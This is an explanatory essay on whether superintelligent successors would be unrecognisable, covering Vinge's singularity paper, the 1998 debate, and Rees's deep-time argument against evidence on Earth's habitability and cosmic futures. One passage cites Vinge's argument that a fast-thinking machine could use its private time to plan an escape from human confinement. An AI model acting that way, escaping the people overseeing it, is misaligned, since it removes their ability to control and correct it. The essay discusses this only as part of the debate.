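# Would Superintelligent Successors Be Unrecognisably Different from Humans? The Singularity Thesis and Its Critics

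## What does the claim that our successors would be unrecognisable say?

Writers on the distant future often suggest that humans are a stage on the way to something else. A *successor* is any being, biological or artificial, that descends from humans or that humans made, and that takes over their leading place. A successor is also a *posthuman* if its capacities or nature lie well outside the human range. The boldest version of the suggestion is that successors would be unrecognisable, meaning that a person of today who met one would find nothing familiar in it and could not follow its thinking or guess what it would do.

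The idea has a slow form and a fast form. The slow form comes from the cosmologist Martin Rees, who argued in *Deep Time And The Far Future* (2011) that far more time lies ahead than has passed, enough for greater changes than those that led from single-celled organisms to humans. In a remark that the Long Now Foundation printed to announce a lecture, he said that any creatures alive when the Sun dies will be "as different from us as we are from bacteria or amoebae". They need not be flesh and blood, since the future may lie with artefacts that humans create and that then direct their own development, as he suggested in Prospect's *Science of eternity*.

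The fast form of the claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He predicted that a change of that size would happen within his audience's lifetimes, and added that people living before it could not foresee what would come after.

### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge presented *Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) claimed that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that the only fitting comparison was the rise of human life on Earth. In his abstract for the symposium, he predicted that the means to create them would arrive within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

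Vinge used *Singularity* to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future fail. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, and from physics, where it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Nothing has to become infinite, though the word has misled many readers into thinking so. Vinge's event begins with the first mind that is even slightly better than human. This is a lower threshold than *superintelligence*, which usually means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He expected superintelligence to follow because the first such mind could help to make the next one.

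Vinge credited two forerunners. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Von Neumann used the word "singularity", but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress that had become very fast. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of inventions that nobody would properly absorb.

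In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge accepted that an intelligence explosion would follow, but he wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

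Vinge saw four routes to this point. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might improve the human brain itself. Most later discussion has concentrated on the first route, but Vinge suspected that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, were a much easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on a working mind should be simpler than figuring out what a mind is and making one from nothing.

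The route to superintelligence affects how much our successors would resemble us, because a successor that began as a person starts out with a person's memories and attachments. The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and remember their roots. He did not think this made amplification safe, because humans carry competitive instincts from millions of years of evolution, and a creature designed from scratch might be gentler.

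The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, about four years of that window remain.

The forecast rested on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge described how it could fail. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. A minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Vinge conceded that there might never be a Singularity if the minority was right, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machine minds are not a practical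 prospect. In that case, hardware would improve for a while and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further.

The paper's distinction between two sorts of superhuman mind is the part that bears most directly on recognisability. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-level mind that runs faster. Vinge introduced it to explain why a machine would be hard to confine. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have years of private time to plan an escape. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that is better in kind. To show that speed alone does not produce such a mind, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no. He complained that much speculation about superintelligence implicitly assumed the weak sort, when the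 strong sort was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he described several features, most of them to do with communication. Humans exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing. Strongly superhuman entities could communicate at many different rates, some of them vastly higher, and at the highest rates the line between one mind and another would start to blur. Such beings might copy parts of themselves and merge with parts of others, and a self might grow to handle a large problem and shrink again for a small one. He thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit them, because those ideas are based on isolated, unchanging minds with limited connections between them.

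Yet even here he allowed for some continuity. He wrote that some notions of ethics would probably still apply, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He thought a mind that grew without limit would be everything the original had been and much more, but he doubted whether it could feel any fellowship with the person it once was.

Vinge reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. In an earlier statement, reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he claimed that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

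This is weak evidence. Some novelists found it hard to imagine minds greater than their own, but their difficulty in 1993 does not establish that such minds are beyond understanding. The problem rarely stops science-fiction writers from telling stories, as Broderick (2012) observed, since they can at least describe the progress leading up to such minds.

### The debate of 1998

By the late 1990s futurists often discussed the Singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought their conversations too diffuse to test anything. To force a closer examination, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The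 physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Good were also invited, but none of them is among the thirteen. The commentators were mostly futurists and science-fiction writers, and their objections are more interesting because many of them were well disposed to the idea.

Vinge noted in his reply that the usual objection in earlier years had been that nobody could build a machine equal to a human. The critics he was replying to mostly granted that such a machine could be built, but attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson asked Vinge to disavow the "opaque wall", arguing that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept intelligent people from thinking past a certain point.

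Vinge answered by reducing his position to two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for some years. The second is that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

The second statement is much weaker than the claim of a wall, since something "less understandable" may still be understood to a considerable degree. The 1993 statement also treated both the posthumans and their world as strange, whereas the restatement is about progress, meaning the inventions and changes that such beings would bring about. A person could find those baffling and still understand something of the minds behind them.

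Vinge distinguished a mild version of the claim from a strong one. In the mild version, progress and technology in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from anything earlier and harder to know. He considered this "still very credible". In the strong version, the superhumans themselves are unknowable. His intuition still favoured this version, but he said that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed picture had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. Hanson was disappointed, and concluded on the email list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. The concept had indeed become much less dramatic, but Hanson's summary is slightly unfair because it leaves out the loss of understanding, which is a separate claim that could be false.

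Another message to the list, Hanson's *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, connects Vinge's picture with Rees's. Most people will grant that descendants could become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Hanson wrote that Vinge's distinctive claim was that the same thing would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. On this reading, Vinge and Rees agree about the outcome but differ by a factor of many millions about how long it will take.

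The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another contributor, found three separate ideas in the word "Singularity". *Verticality* is technological change so rapid that a graph of it points almost straight up. *Superintelligence* is the creation of minds beyond the human level. *Unpredictability* is the thesis that we cannot know anything useful about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no Singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He regarded this as a question about words, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other. Vinge treated verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, which makes superintelligence the central idea.

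Bostrom doubted that what follows the Singularity is unpredictable. He pointed out that this claim goes further than admitting we are ignorant now, because it implies that thinking harder could never reduce our ignorance. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell how anything they did now would affect what happened afterwards.

Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, classified the meanings of "singularity" differently, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick used this classification in his comment. In the *transcension*, humans change themselves by augmentation or by moving into computers until they become something completely different and unknowable. The *inflexion point* is the moment when an S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is a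 date after which people can no longer foresee or follow much of what happens. Vinge said that the horizon was part of what he had meant by the word.

These three ideas describe different things. The inflexion point concerns the rate of progress, and it could pass without any new kind of being appearing. The horizon depends on how much the observer knows, so a better-informed observer would have a more distant one. Only the transcension is about what successors are like. An argument for a prediction horizon therefore does not directly support the view that successors will be unrecognisable, although writers have often moved from one to the other as if it did. Sandberg thought the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas, because people who accept it tend to stop inquiring, much as a believer may stop once something is attributed to the will of God.

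Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use. One is the literal claim that progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which he said few if any people find plausible. He also remarked that Vinge's own essay uses several of the nine.

The word "unknowable" often covers two distinct claims. The *incomprehensibility claim* is that humans could not understand how a superintelligence thinks or what it knows. The *unpredictability claim* is that humans can form no useful expectations about a world that superintelligence has shaped. The first claim does not imply the second, because people can often predict what they do not understand. For example, a passenger who knows nothing about jet engines can still be confident of landing in Madrid.

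### Five ways of being unrecognisable

"Unrecognisable" is as loose a word as "singularity", and a successor could deserve it in at least five respects.

A successor could be unrecognisable in five respects. The most obvious is its body: what it consists of, how large it is, and whether it is one object or a process spread over many machines. The second is its way of thinking, which covers how it reasons, what concepts it uses and whether it has a single stable self. Vinge's copying and merging minds are strange mainly in this respect. The third is its behaviour, which outsiders can observe and which is recognisable to the extent that humans can form correct expectations about it. The fourth is its values, or what it aims at and cares about. The fifth is its experience, or what it is like to be that creature, if it is like anything.

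Bostrom's contribution to the debate illustrates why experience should be considered separately. He imagined posthumans filling the universe with the most intense pleasure possible. A human might know this as an abstract fact but have no idea how the pleasure felt. Bostrom wrote that posthumans would then be incomprehensible in one sense, but that humans might still usefully predict much of what they did and even how they thought. He also imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. Hardly any purpose could be further from human values, but an observer who knew it would have a fair idea of what to expect.

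An imagined case shows that a successor could differ from us in some of the five ways but not in others. Suppose that engineers scan a woman's brain in full detail and run the result as a program on a computer, which the debaters called uploading, and that the copy works. Its body is very unlike a human one, since it has no face, no metabolism and no fixed location, and there may be several of it. It thinks exactly as she does, because the program reproduces the organisation of her brain. It remembers her childhood and makes the same mistakes in arithmetic. It also has her values, at least at first, because the copying didn't change them. Friends who talked to it would recognise her.

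People disagree about whether it has her experiences. Someone who believes that the right organisation is enough for a mind will say it does, while someone persuaded by Searle may say it has no experiences at all. Both could accept everything in the previous paragraph, so agreement on the other four respects does not settle the fifth.

If the computer ran a million times faster than a brain, the ratio in Vinge's prison example, the copy would live through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. If a friend took ten seconds to answer a question, the copy would wait nearly four subjective months. Its dealings with ordinary people would soon look very odd, though its mind would work by the same principles as before. Vinge wrote on the email list that uploading in this conservative form yields only weak superhumanity, since the uploaded people would not themselves become much greater. But he argued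 in his 1993 paper that a mind whose capacity stays the same would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. At this speed, three thousand years pass in a little over a day. To avoid that end, the copy would have to grow, and its way of thinking might then start to differ from hers, whether or not its values changed too.

Vinge's reply to Hanson suggests another mixed case, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. It would base its decisions on an enormous amount of processing below awareness, as people do on a smaller scale, and would seem rather like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Talking to it could feel familiar even if no human could trace how it reached its conclusions.

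### The argument in steps

The claim that intelligence can grow is fairly modest and does not concern bodies, values or experiences. Concluding that our successors would be unrecognisable requires a series of further assumptions, which their defenders seldom set out together. In order, they are as follows.

1. Intelligence can rise far above the human level, and the beings in which it does so will take the lead from humans. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, gave a reason for the second half: human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, so whoever has more of it would set the pace.

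2. Life and intelligence have a very long future, much longer than their past. This is Rees's starting point.

3. Given time, complexity and intelligence do go on growing. A long future does not guarantee it. In Vinge's account of a failed Singularity the years pass, the hardware levels off and no greater mind ever appears.

4. The growth adds up to a difference in kind, on the scale of the difference between humans and bacteria. Speed alone would not be enough, as the fast-running dog was meant to show.

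5. The change takes years or decades instead of billions of years. Rees's version of the conclusion can do without this step. Vinge's cannot, and it decides whether anyone now alive might meet a successor.

6. Humans could not understand minds so different from their own. This is the incomprehensibility claim, and it needs a reason why a difference in kind should also be a barrier to understanding.

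7. Humans could form no useful expectations about what such minds would do or what world they would make. This is the unpredictability claim, and it does not follow from step 6.

8. Successors would keep no human values or traits by which a person might know them. The copied woman is a counterexample on the day she wakes up, so a defender has to argue that such an inheritance would wear away.

9. Therefore our successors will be unrecognisable in thought, behaviour and values, as well as in body. If only step 8 fails, they will be beings whose minds and actions baffle humans but who still care about some of the same things.

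## Does more time lie ahead of life and intelligence than behind them?

The slow form of the claim rests on comparing how long life has existed with how long it and its successors have left. In his 2011 essay, Rees reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Life on Earth took more than four billion years to get from its first forms to humans.
2. The Sun formed 4.5 billion years ago and has fuel for another 6 billion, so it is less than halfway through its life. After its death the universe will go on expanding, perhaps for ever.
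3. Humans are therefore an early species, and their descendants have abundant time to change, on Earth or far beyond it.
4. These descendants will change faster than natural selection allowed, because genetic modification and machine intelligence work more quickly, and because anyone who settles beyond Earth will be under harsh pressure to adapt.
5. So posthuman evolution could bring more diversity, and greater changes in kind, than the evolution that led from single cells to humans.

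Rees wrote only that there is time for such changes, and he left open whether time alone produces complexity. He was also cautious about the cosmology, remarking that few cosmologists would lay firm odds on what happens beyond a few tens of billions of years.

The fourth step matters more than it first appears. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) estimated that designed evolution would take centuries where Darwinian evolution needs thousands of centuries, about a thousandfold difference. If that ratio held throughout, a change as large as the one that took four billion years would take about four million. The arithmetic is crude, but it shows that someone who accepts Rees's view of technological speed does not need the Sun's remaining billions of years, let alone an endless universe, to expect a change that large. The cosmic timescales matter most to readers who doubt that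 change will be fast.

Rees has varied the argument over the years. In an essay adapted from a lecture, he gave the Sun about 5 billion more years instead of 6. He also relied on a much shorter period, suggesting that computers might develop over the next billion years as dramatically as life did between the Precambrian, which ended about 540 million years ago, and the arrival of humans. He gave machines a larger role in the later versions. In the 2011 essay, he left open whether posthumans would be organic, but in a longer essay for BBVA OpenMind, he called it inevitable that the long-range future lies with machines.

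His reason, given in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), is that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" organic brains. He argued that humans may already be close to those limits and that silicon computers have no such limits. He added that machines do not depend on Earth's biosphere. They need no air, may prefer to build where there is no gravity, and, if nearly immortal, could make a journey of thousands of years to another star.

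The claim about independence from Earth is more convincing than the claim about limits. Computers have physical limits because they need energy and must get rid of heat, and elsewhere Rees wrote more cautiously that "fewer" limits constrain them. His own example in the BBVA OpenMind essay counts against the claim about limits. The computer that beat a Go champion in 2016 probably used several hundred kilowatts, roughly ten thousand times the 30 watts or so used by the champion's brain. A machine can still outgrow a brain, because its builders can keep adding hardware and electricity, while the skull limits the brain's size.

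### How long Earth stays habitable

The Sun grows brighter as it burns its hydrogen, and the extra heat will make Earth's surface uninhabitable long before the Sun swells up and swallows the inner planets. Climate modellers often use a formula in which the Sun's brightness after *t* billion years, relative to today's, is 1 / (1 − 0.38*t*/4.55). By this formula, the Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in one billion years and 20 per cent brighter in two.

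Plants may die from lack of carbon dioxide before the surface overheats. Rain dissolves carbon dioxide from the air and carries it to silicate rocks, where it reacts. Rivers wash the products into the sea, where they end up as carbonate rock, and volcanoes eventually return the carbon to the air. Rocks weather faster in a warm climate, so warming speeds the removal of carbon dioxide, which cools the planet again. This cycle has regulated Earth's temperature for billions of years. As the Sun brightens, however, it can only hold the temperature down by leaving less and less carbon dioxide in the air. Land plants will therefore die either from lack of carbon dioxide or, if weathering removes too little of it, from heat.

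James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield, who first raised the problem in 1982, estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years. They assumed it would end when carbon dioxide fell to about 150 parts per million, too little for the most common kind of photosynthesis. Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, pointed out that another group of plants, which includes maize and sugar cane, can live on less than 10 parts per million. They estimated that the biosphere would last 0.9 billion years if plants run out of carbon dioxide first and 1.5 billion if the heat becomes too great first. Earth might lose its water to space within a further billion years. For three decades, most researchers' estimates stayed near 0.9 billion years.

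Animals also need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of Earth's chemistry and climate about 400,000 times with randomly drawn settings, starting 600 million years ago. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with something like today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued them into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It then collapsed quickly, mainly because temperatures rose and plants had too little carbon dioxide.

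Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, lengthened the earlier estimate for plants by changing three assumptions. Recent measurements suggest that weathering responds to temperature only about half as strongly as earlier modellers supposed, in which case carbon dioxide does not fall far enough to starve the hardiest plants. They lowered the minimum carbon dioxide plants need from 10 parts per million to 2.9, because several species are known to survive on very little. They also raised the temperature at which plants die from 50°C to 65°C, because a grass that grows near hot springs can survive weeks of such heat around its roots if it carries a particular fungus that itself carries a particular virus. With these changes, land plants last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years before heat kills them.

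One grass helped by two infections is weak evidence for a heat limit on all plants, but using the older limit of 50°C only lowers the estimate to the bottom of the range. The assumption about weathering matters more, and two later studies examined parts of it. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added seafloor weathering, which the earlier model had left out. If that process responds strongly to temperature, the remaining lifespan is about 300 million years shorter and plants die of starvation after all. They also let volcanic activity vary at random. Moderate variation made little difference, but when they combined the largest variation they tried with strong seafloor weathering, plants died out within 0.8 billion years in 84 per cent of runs. They concluded that a lifespan of more than a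 billion years is still likely.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model that simulates clouds, winds and ice, and found that the simpler models of earlier work exaggerated how much a brighter Sun would warm the planet. If the thermostat works perfectly, carbon dioxide falls below 10 parts per million after 1.35 billion years, though cactus-like plants and water plants might survive until 1.84 billion. If carbon dioxide stays at its present level, the planet becomes too hot for most land plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion. These are upper limits, and in another group's three-dimensional model a runaway greenhouse effect begins after only 1.1 billion years.

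The longer estimates for plants are hard to reconcile with the estimate for oxygen, since oxygen collapses in Ozaki and Reinhard's model largely because plants run short of carbon dioxide. They described the causes of that shortage, a brightening Sun and a cooling mantle, as largely undisputed, but Graham's group has since questioned how far carbon dioxide will fall. If weathering responds weakly to temperature, oxygen may well last longer too, though this is an inference from combining the two studies and neither reports it as a result.

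Microbes will outlast all other life on Earth. In *Swansong Biospheres*, O'Malley-James, Greaves and their colleagues (2012) identified places where life could shelter on a dying Earth, such as high mountains and ice-trapping caves. They found that single-celled life might survive at high latitudes for up to another 2.8 billion years.

Even on the most generous of these estimates, life on Earth has more time behind it than ahead of it, so Rees's premise is false if it refers to Earth's biosphere. Life has lasted about four billion years and has at most 2.8 billion left, and for much of that time it would consist of microbes in refuges.

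The result is different for complex life. Land plants are less than half a billion years old, and animals are only a little older. Both have more time ahead than behind if the planet can support them for another billion years. Rees also allowed about a billion years when he compared the future of computers with evolution since the Precambrian. Earth may therefore have enough time left for much more evolution, though less than he usually claims.

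Technology could extend the period. Haqq-Misra and Wolf list sunshades in space, reflective particles in the upper air, moving Earth to a wider orbit, and removing matter from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. All of these need somebody with very advanced technology who wants to keep the biosphere alive. They also mention that the biosphere could last longer without technology if plants adapted to living high in the atmosphere and eventually spread into space, but only as an example of what evolution might conceivably do.

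The multibillion-year future that Rees describes therefore requires life to leave Earth or change its physical basis, and probably both. In his BBVA OpenMind essay, he says interstellar travel is a task for posthumans because the journeys take longer than a human life. He presents the long future as the reason to expect beings very unlike us, but only beings already unlike us could use most of it. Ordinary humans who never built such successors would have about a billion years on Earth, and perhaps some time in settlements around the Sun. Rees can reply that technology will produce the successors within centuries, early enough to use the long future. But then his expectation of great change rests on his view of technology, and the billions of years only determine how long the changed beings might last.

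### What the stars allow

The supply of energy beyond Earth will last much longer. A star's lifetime depends mainly on its mass, and small stars last longest because they burn their fuel slowly. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, put the lifetime of the smallest red dwarfs, which have 8 per cent of the Sun's mass, at about 10 trillion years, some 700 times the present age of the universe. Their formula gives a lifetime of about 4.5 trillion years for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. New stars will become rare within tens of billions of years as galaxies use up their cold gas, but existing red dwarfs will go on shining for trillions of years after that.

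Loeb and colleagues estimated when in cosmic history life is most likely to appear. They combined the rate at which stars form, the number of stars of each mass and how long those stars last. Lacking better information, they assumed that every star has the same chance of an Earth-like planet and every such planet the same chance of life. On these assumptions, the most likely time is about ten trillion years from now, around the smallest stars. They put the chance of life arriving as early as we did at about 0.1 per cent.

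This gives some support to Rees's view that humans came early in cosmic history, but that support depends on red dwarfs being fit for life. Young red dwarfs flare violently and may strip the air from nearby planets. If only stars about as heavy as the Sun can host life, then the peak falls at the present time, and our being here now is not odd. Loeb and colleagues note that anyone who insists we are typical has to conclude that red dwarfs are hazardous to life. Searching for signs of life in the atmospheres of their planets would give better evidence than either assumption.

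The calculation also concerns where life begins, whereas the question for successors is how long an existing lineage can continue. Machines that need only energy could collect light from a red dwarf whose planets have no air. If Rees is right that minds can leave biology behind, the long lifetimes of small stars support his case whether or not life ever begins near one.

### Thinking for ever in a cooling universe

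After the last stars go out, any remaining life will have to live on a fixed store of energy. In *Time without end*, Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that this could be enough for ever. Rees, who had studied the opposite ending, in which the universe collapses in a "Big Crunch", recalled in Prospect that Dyson would not consider it because it gave him "a feeling of claustrophobia". Dyson also insisted in his paper that nobody can calculate the distant future of the universe in detail without including what life and intelligence might do to it.

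Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on a particular material, so it could move into bodies suited to the cold. He also postulated a scaling law: a creature at half the temperature does everything half as fast, and each step of its thinking takes half as much energy. At temperature *T*, it thinks at a rate proportional to *T* and uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*². Cooling therefore reduces its energy use more than it slows its thinking. But the greatest rate at which the creature can radiate heat falls as *T*³, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could lose it.

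Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to its temperature *T*, and keeps shedding heat while it sleeps. Averaged over sleeping and waking, its rate of thinking is proportional to *T*² and its rate of energy use to *T*³. If the temperature falls with time *t* as *t* to the power −0.4, the rate of thinking falls as *t* to the power −0.8 and the rate of energy use as *t* to the power −1.2. Over all future time, the total amount of thinking is then infinite, but the total energy used is finite. The same holds if 0.4 is replaced by any number between one third and one half. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity could last for ever on the energy that the Sun gives out in about eight hours.

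The creature's total amount of thinking has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly. With the exponent of 0.4, it increases as the fifth root of elapsed time, so it doubles only when the elapsed time has grown 32-fold. In an interview, Dyson said that neighbours could also stay in touch by radio over any distance, with messages that grow slower and slower but always have time to arrive.

This scheme needs a universe that keeps cooling towards absolute zero, which was a reasonable assumption in 1979. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, which in the simplest account is a constant property of empty space. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that life in such a universe must end. Acceleration carries distant galaxies out of reach, so any civilisation can gather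 only a finite amount of energy. It also surrounds every observer with a horizon that gives off faint, constant radiation at a temperature of the order of 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Nothing can usefully cool below that temperature, so every thought requires at least a certain amount of energy. A civilisation with a finite supply of energy can therefore have only a finite number of thoughts.

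They also objected to Dyson's plan for a universe whose expansion does not accelerate. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. A finite physical system can also change its energy only in steps, and once the temperature is low enough, the creature cannot make even the smallest one. Dyson replied that this rules out only digital life, which stores information in separate states. An analog creature might store it in smoothly varying quantities, such as the distances between drifting particles. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) concludes that the core of Dyson's argument survives if analog computers replace digital ones, but that his scenario fails if the expansion keeps accelerating, as Dyson acknowledged.

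Another possible way out is a reversible computer, which could in principle calculate without erasing anything and so avoid the minimum heat that erasing produces. Krauss and Starkman recognised this possibility but criticised it. A machine with a finite memory has only a finite number of states, so if it ran for ever it would eventually repeat itself, which is close to the tape loop that Vinge feared for a mind that never grows.

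The outcome therefore depends on dark energy, and since 2025 the simplest account of it, that it stays constant, has looked less secure. In March of that year the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published measurements based on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang and the brightness of exploding stars, the measurements fitted a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the team used, and physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Later in 2025 the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated the catalogue that had given the highest figure, which reduced it from 4.2 to 3.2.

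If dark energy faded away completely, the acceleration would stop and Dyson's scheme would be possible again. Fading could also lead to collapse. In *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye fitted the new data with a slowly changing field added to a constant energy of empty space. In their best fit the constant is negative, so it would eventually pull the universe together. The universe would stop expanding in about 11 billion years and collapse roughly 20 billion years from now.

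Other models fit the same observations but predict endless expansion. The measurements show what dark energy has done so far, and predictions of what it will do next depend on the theory used to extend them. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, Rees wrote that the push behind the acceleration might one day reverse. An earlier survey of the rival models, *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), found that life eventually dies out in most of them.

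A collapse of the universe would cut short the trillions of years that red dwarfs seem to allow, but in theory it need not mean less thinking. *The Beginning and the End* also discusses the "omega point" theory, in which a collapsing universe of a special kind provides unlimited energy and unlimited computational steps before its final moment. Nobody has shown that our universe is of that kind.

The table brings the three scales together. Figures are in years before and after the present.

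| What has to last | Time behind | Time ahead | More ahead than behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any life on Earth | About 4 billion | Up to 2.8 billion (O'Malley-James and Greaves) | No |
| Land plants | Less than 0.5 billion | 0.9–1.5 billion (Caldeira and Kasting); 1.6–1.86 billion (Graham and colleagues) | Yes, two to four times |
| Air rich in oxygen | About 0.5 billion near present levels | 1.08 billion, give or take 0.14 (Ozaki and Reinhard) | Yes, about twice |
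| The Sun | 4.5 billion | 5–6 billion (Rees) | Yes, slightly |
| The smallest red dwarfs | At most 13.8 billion | Up to 10 trillion (Loeb and colleagues) | Yes, some 700 times |
| The universe, with constant dark energy | 13.8 billion | No end, but finite energy for thought | Yes |
| The universe, in the model of Luu, Qiu and Tye | 13.8 billion | About 20 billion | Yes, slightly |

Rees's conclusion requires thought to continue for only a few billion years beyond Earth, not for ever. Even the model that ends in a crunch allows that much time, but his successors would have to exist and be able to live away from a planet like this one.

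### Time available and time survived

Our descendants may die out long before the universe becomes unusable. In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, the astronomer J. Richard Gott proposed a simple estimate of how long they will survive.

Gott assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which we are observing, so the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in our species' total lifespan. On this assumption, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of that lifespan. If 2.5 per cent of it has passed, 97.5 per cent remains and the future is 39 times as long as the past; if 97.5 per cent has passed, the future is one thirty-ninth as long. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so there is a 95 per cent chance that its future will last between about 7,700 years and 11.7 million years.

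By the same reasoning, the chance that more time lies ahead of us than behind us is one half, because that is the chance that we are in the first half of our species' lifespan. Gott's assumption guarantees this result for a species of any age. His method therefore cannot support the view that far more time lies ahead of us than behind us, and it makes very long futures improbable. If something has already lasted *x* years, the chance that it will last at least another *y* years is *x* / (*x* + *y*). The chance that our species will last another four million years, the time that fast evolution might need to repeat the change from single cells to humans, is about 7 per cent. For another billion years, it is about 3 in 10,000.

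The main objection to the method is that it ignores almost everything we know. The physicist Carlton Caves made this objection in 2000, using dogs as an example. By Gott's rule, a ten-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching twenty. Anybody who knows dogs would bet against that, and Caves offered to do so with real dogs. The rule is right only for someone who has no idea how long such things usually last. It amounts to starting with the belief that a lifespan is as likely to fall between one and ten years as between one billion and ten billion, and then updating only on the present age. In the case of our own species, we also know how long other mammal species have tended to last, and that humans have built weapons and technologies that no other mammal had.

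Another problem is that the estimate depends on what we count. For life on Earth, which is four billion years old, the estimated future is between about 100 million and 156 billion years. For civilisation since the beginning of farming, which is about 10,000 years old, it is between about 260 and 390,000 years. And if *Homo sapiens* ends because its descendants have become something else, as Rees predicts, then a short future for the species is no evidence against a long one for its successors.

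Rees bases his own judgement on the kind of particular knowledge that Gott leaves out. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he put the odds of our present civilisation surviving this century at no better than fifty-fifty, mainly because new technologies, above all in biology, give small groups the power to do enormous harm. This is his opinion, and he did not derive it from a model. It also concerns civilisation, which could collapse without everyone dying. In the 2019 essay he described the bad outcome as an "anarchic and depleted planet", on which human follies had closed off the longer future.

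If the chance of surviving a century stayed at one half, the chance of surviving ten in a row would be about one in a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation would need to cut its average risk per century to about one in 14 million. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, Rees wrote that self-sustaining communities away from Earth would ensure that advanced life survived even the worst catastrophe here. He expects no more than a few pioneers to have set up such bases by 2100, so nearly everyone would still be on Earth during the century he considers most dangerous.

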